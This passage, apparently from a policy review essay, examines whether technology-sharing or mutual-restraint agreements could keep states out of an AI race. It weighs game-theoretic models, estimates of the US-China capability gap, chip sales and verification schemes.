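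The leader blocks the transfer if the laggard has less than an eighth of the leader's technology. A laggard that far behind is too poor to arm heavily, and the leader prefers to keep it that way. Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap.

The trap is wider when the laggard absorbs technology poorly. If the laggard could reach only 60 per cent of the leader's level after a transfer, the leader would block any laggard that started below 22.5 per cent. If it could never get past a third, the leader would not share at all, because the laggard would use everything it learned to make arms. A better chance of peace narrows the trap. With an even chance of peace and full absorption, the leader blocks only laggards that start below about 5 per cent.

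The proposal calls for sharing technology with states that cannot compete, but these states are likely to be far behind and to absorb technology poorly, and in those conditions the leader in this model refuses to share. Giving a weak rival only a little dual-use technology would make matters worse, because it would bring the extra arms without the extra prosperity. In the model, raising a laggard's technology from 5 to 10 per cent of the leader's reduces the leader's payoff from 0.64 to 0.54, whereas sharing with a laggard at 20 per cent would raise it.

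The model leaves out the promise to stay out of a dangerous race, which might be valuable enough to change the leader's mind. The model also helps explain why suppliers could share reactors with many weak NPT members. Most of those countries were not the suppliers' enemies, and inspections made it harder for them to use the technology for weapons. A deal between bitter rivals would start without the first advantage.

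Camacho and colleagues tested the model by measuring technology transfers with cross-border patents and treating sanctions as a sign of conflict. They classed the half of countries with the most patents as leaders and the rest as laggards. Their statistical analysis of 62,176 observations controls for each country's circumstances in each year and for lasting differences between pairs of countries. The main estimates imply that, between a leader and a laggard under sanctions, doubling the gap in patents is associated with about 6 per cent fewer transfers to the laggard. Doubling the laggard's own patents, their measure of how well it absorbs technology, is associated with about 17 per cent more transfers.

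These results agree with the model, but the estimated effect of the gap depends on how the researchers set up the test. When they leave out the measure of absorption, doubling the gap is associated with less than 1 per cent fewer transfers. They calculate both measures from patent counts, so the two effects are hard to separate. When they compare only the top quarter of countries with the bottom quarter, the effect of absorption is no longer statistically significant.

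Sanctions are also an imperfect sign of hostility, since governments impose them for many reasons. Camacho and colleagues tried using long-standing strategic rivalries instead but found only 75 observations, and military disputes provided fewer than 30. Their evidence therefore comes mostly from countries whose quarrels are milder than those that would make a technology race dangerous.

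## Could such agreements work in the race for advanced AI?

The leading AI companies are American and their closest competitors are Chinese, so writers on the AI race usually treat the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. Companies rather than governments build the models and sell them to the public, so outsiders can test them and estimate the capability gap, which they could not do with an unfinished bomb.

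Many of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. A company makes a model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, so the gap between the two kinds is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

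### How far behind is China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so some of the lagging models are American.

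The count depends heavily on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the figure grows by one every day until a stronger open-weight model appears. Customers could use Kimi over the internet from 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and on that day it was 52 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute thinks the gap in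 hacking has narrowed. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions they can find online.

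Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, shows how far a company's claims and an outside test can differ. Moonshot said the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. American and British government testers then examined its hacking ability, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

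### What public scores leave out

Public scores leave out unreleased models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private ones. Suppose an American company leads its Chinese rival by three months on public scores, but has an unreleased model four months ahead of its public one. If the Chinese company releases every model as soon as it is ready, the real gap is seven months. If it also holds models back, the real gap is smaller.

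Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a model that most people could not use. When the company announced it in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 also had a strong ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their timing roughly agrees with Epoch AI's.

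Scores also leave out computing power. A test measures how well one copy of a model does a task, not how many copies a country can run or how large a model it can train next. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips might match its scores but be able to do only a tenth of the work. A Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), acknowledges that Chinese companies have less computing power and money than their American rivals. For this reason, Roussel and colleagues define the capability gap in their model of an AI moratorium to include computing power, research progress and the size of the economy.

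The models of sharing depend on a laggard's chance of winning, which even a perfect measure of the gap in months would not show. A three-month gap would matter little if the decisive breakthrough were ten years away, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems began to improve themselves, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects AI systems to improve themselves eventually.

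None of these measurements suggests that China is too far behind to compete. Most other countries fit that description much better because they have no company anywhere near the front of the race, but they are also doing little of the research that an agreement would stop.

### What could the leader share?

A leader in AI could share chips, access to its models, the models' weights, or methods for making models safe. The table gives a rough judgement of what each would do.

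| What the leader shares | Does it show how capable the recipient is? | Does it reduce the recipient's reason to race? | Does it help the recipient catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Only if the leader can see how the recipient uses them | A little, mainly by making it less urgent to produce chips at home | Yes |
| Access over the internet | Partly, since the leader sees the requests | Yes, if the recipient mainly wants to use AI | Somewhat, since the recipient can learn from the answers |
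| Weights | Hardly at all | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, and the leader cannot take them back |
| Safety methods | Hardly at all | Only if fear of accidents matters to it | Not much, unless they also improve performance |

Model weights have already lost much of their value as an inducement not to race, because Chinese companies give theirs away. Any state can download a model about three months behind the best closed one and pay only for the computers to run it. If the United States offered weights to a state that promised not to race, that state would gain little more than those three months of progress. China, usually cast as the laggard, is itself one of the main sources of shared technology.

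Access is easier to withdraw, but a company that has it can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. 佘 describes repeated American accusations that Chinese progress depends on distillation, and Moonshot's reply that Kimi K3 owed its performance to original design. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the commentary takes the new model's improvement as proof that Chinese companies can advance without copying. One release cannot settle this, since the model might still have benefited from answers that its makers collected earlier.

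If distillation works well, an online interface is less safe to share than Stafford and Trager assumed. The leader could limit requests or watch for suspicious patterns, but a recipient with many honest users would still have plenty of answers to train its own model on.

Chips present the opposite problem. They contain none of the leader's knowledge about how to build models, but a state can use them for whatever research it likes. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss adding a second processor to each AI chip as a possible remedy. It would check what the chip has done and restrict what it can do. The states in an agreement would approve the processor's rules for a limited time. If they could not agree on the next set, the chips would lock or fall back to a few basic uses.

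In a technology-sharing agreement, this would make chips more like a regular payment. The leader could give a laggard a large stock of chips and still stop the benefit if the laggard broke its promise. But the laggard would have to trust the leader not to switch off the chips for other reasons. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in their own scheme, in which a state that can block new rules could demand excessive concessions from the others. They suggest letting some of the approving states extend the old rules.

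Inspectors would also have to find tampered chips. If they took apart one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. That might deter a state from building a large secret data centre, but it would do little to protect the leader's model weights, since an attacker might need to defeat only one device to copy them.

Safety methods are the least useful of the four for identifying laggards, but they may help states slow down together. In the September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, faster safety research lowers the level of danger at which two firms will hold back. In one version of their model, there is a constant risk of disaster per unit of time once AI is ahead of safety. If safety research speeds up from half to three-quarters of the pace of all-out development, the risk needed to make restraint possible halves. This is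 more encouraging than the result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where better safety could tempt states to use more powerful technology. The results differ mainly because safety research makes a given attempt less risky in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it raises the capability firms can reach without any risk.

### Actual proposals and chip sales

Several proposals for sharing AI already exist, but they were made for reasons other than keeping states out of a race. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in February 2025, surveys ways to share computing power and other resources, access to AI systems, and the money that companies earn from those systems. The reasons it gives include economic development, greater technological independence for poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such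 as stronger partnerships. A state that got what it wanted this way might have less reason to build its own frontier models, but greater technological independence would make it better able to build them.

Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) is closer to the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use tools such as export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The benefits would give states a reason to join, and the controls would make it harder to race alone. The proposal doesn't use the benefits or the controls to find out which states could compete, and its members would include leading states that kept developing frontier AI.

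American policy on selling chips to China has changed several times. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips, mainly on the grounds that they could help the Chinese military. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. He did not include the newer Blackwell chips that American companies were buying. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for chips like the H200 by default and began deciding case by case.

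Selling China an older technology while keeping the newest one looks a little like Stafford and Trager's exchange of one old discovery for each new one. But China did not promise to give up any research in return, so the sales could not keep it out of the race and could help it catch up.

The sales had a different strategic purpose. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the sale of a weaker Nvidia chip that he wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology. This resembles Gallini's theory of licensing, in which a firm sells its technology to a competitor to give it less reason to develop its own. Such sales might discourage Chinese research on chips, but the race that worries most scholars is over the models that run on them. Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the weaker chip. A state may refuse even useful technology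 if it sees the offer as a way to make it dependent.

The Gulf states are further behind in AI than China, so sales to them are a better comparison with the proposal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The conditions concerned security and reporting, and American officials wanted the region to rely on American rather than Chinese technology. Neither country promised to stop developing its own models. The reporting requirements might reveal something about the companies' capabilities, but the agreements reward staying with American suppliers more than staying out of a race.

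### If companies hide their best models

Mutual restraint is another way to make the AI race safer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several other American AI companies soon agreed. Any such arrangement depends on detecting violations quickly, which is hard when companies use new models internally before releasing them.

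Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can hide their latest progress for a fixed time. They also work out how long that time can be before a firm gains by cheating.

Their formula becomes fairly simple if the danger is constant once AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of all-out development, and take the other settings from one of the paper's illustrations. For each unit of a firm's initial profit, restraint is then worth 0.4. Cheating is worth

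(1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

Here L is the delay, a is 1.5 + h and b is 2 + h, where h is the rate at which a disaster arrives. The left-hand term is the cheating firm's profit before its rival notices, and the right-hand term is its profit afterwards. Restraint can last if cheating is worth no more than 0.4. The table shows the longest delay that meets this condition. One unit of time is how long a firm racing at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

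| Rate of disaster, h | Longest delay that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Even at the highest rates, each firm holds back only if it expects the other to, because racing is also a stable outcome at every delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside AI companies and report on their unreleased models, which would shorten the delay. They model profit-maximising firms, but say in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments would probably find it harder to admit a rival's evaluators than companies would to admit independent ones. The result on secrecy also concerns competitors that start out even, so it cannot show how a leader would treat a competitor that is far behind.

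Openness does not always help in this kind of race. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, models firms that are each unsure whether their rival is rational or will never stop. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other somewhat, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting to see the other stop, and so neither stops early. Restraint becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough that a firm that stops can expect its rival to respond promptly.

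### Would the laggard have to pay?

Stafford and Trager assume that the leader compensates the laggard. Aarne and Petrie consider the reverse, in which the laggard makes concessions so that the leader will agree to a treaty. In their model, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. A state gains from racing only if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1

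In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5, the agreement is worth 1, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A state would keep to the agreement unless breaking it gave it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. The same calculation applies to joining, except that one state may already be ahead. They write that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join, given plausible values. But with the values in their main example, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, it would expect 0.96 and would join without any concession.

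The laggard in the refused deal would expect only 0.27 from racing, so it could give up something worth 0.1 to secure the agreement and still be far better off. Aarne and Petrie do not say what it might offer, but it could accept stricter inspections or give way in an unrelated dispute.

The two papers differ on which side should compensate the other because they are about different agreements. Under a treaty that restrains both sides equally, the leader gives up its advantage and the laggard escapes a probable defeat. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader stays in the race and the laggard gives up its chance of winning. A government would therefore have to decide what it wanted a laggard to agree to before it could know whether to offer compensation or ask for it.

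Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth more than 0, racing would be more attractive to both sides, particularly the laggard, which is more likely to be defeated. The laggard would then be willing to concede less.

### Does fear of catastrophe hold states back?

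In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, both states may race, both may pause, or the laggard may race while the leader pauses. Compensating the laggard would make most sense in the third case, because its decision to take the risk is all that prevents a joint pause. The model also includes a situation called Trust, in which both states would prefer to pause together but each worries that the other will take advantage, so they need reassurance more than compensation.

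Sharing the benefits of AI could help in several of these situations, much as sharing profits did in the model by Bova and colleagues. If states have less to gain from winning, they need less fear of catastrophe to find a pause worthwhile. This applies to both the leader and the laggard, as long as they believe the promise to share.

Tan agrees that sharing the prize would help but denies that fear of catastrophe restrains anyone once a race has started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody is certain to deploy a dangerous system, and that it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the state that deployed first gains 10 and the other gains nothing. A state expects 8 − 20 = −12 if it deploys first and −20 if it waits, so going first leaves it 8 better off. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, it would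 expect −192 or −200, and the difference would still be 8. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because the state faces the same risk either way.

The cancellation holds only if waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states that pause together avoid the danger, so a worse catastrophe gives them more reason to pause. Both papers could describe the same race at different times. States that have not yet committed might respond to a warning about the danger, while states that are sure their rival will go ahead might not.

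If the winner in the invented example had to give 30 per cent of its prize to the loser, the advantage of going first would fall from 8 to 3.2. At 50 per cent it would disappear. Tan suggests combining such agreements with verification of AI research, because verification slows development but leaves states tempted to break out near the end. However, the winner would be richer and more powerful than its rival when the payment was due. Without an outside enforcer, a laggard might reasonably expect the winner to keep the whole prize.

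### Is today's gap discouraging or provocative?

Some recent evidence suggests that the gap is large enough to discourage Chinese companies. For about two months in the late summer and autumn of 2026, nearly all the models at the top of the main rankings were American. 佘 recounts that people in China began asking whether domestic models were finished. From late July until the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese companies released smaller, cheaper models but no flagships. They may have begun to lose hope, or they may have been busy preparing their next large models.

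Moonshot then released its new flagship in October. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3 on its main index. The model scored 65.7 on one demanding coding test, just below the 66.4 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The commentary treated the result as a recovery, declaring that "China is back". Moonshot had not given up when it was visibly behind, and coming close seems to have encouraged at least this observer.

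The narrow gap also affects the leader. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July, analysts said it could bring China within "weeks" of the United States. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes growing pressure on American companies and a difficult choice for American policy. In the 2023 model, a leader that knows its rival is close takes more risks if a small lead in performance is likely to decide the race. The government tests showed Kimi K3 well behind in hacking, and they might have eased this pressure if they had received more attention than the company's claims.

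The wider gaps in hacking and on secret tests, along with the American advantage in computing power, support the opposite view. If the true gap is nearer ten months than three, and the leader's unreleased models add to it, Chinese companies may have much less chance of reaching a decisive breakthrough than their public scores suggest. They might then be at the moderate distance where Stafford and Trager found that deals are possible. But neither government can reliably estimate China's chance of winning from these measurements, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether China is far enough behind for a deal.

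Even a larger gap might not make Chinese companies stop. AI models earn money and help with other work long before anyone reaches a decisive breakthrough, so a company with no hope of winning still has reason to continue. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader facing such a rival would share technology only if it feared the rival's accidents enough. American companies have so far shown much more concern about Chinese competitors copying their models than about accidents in Chinese laboratories.
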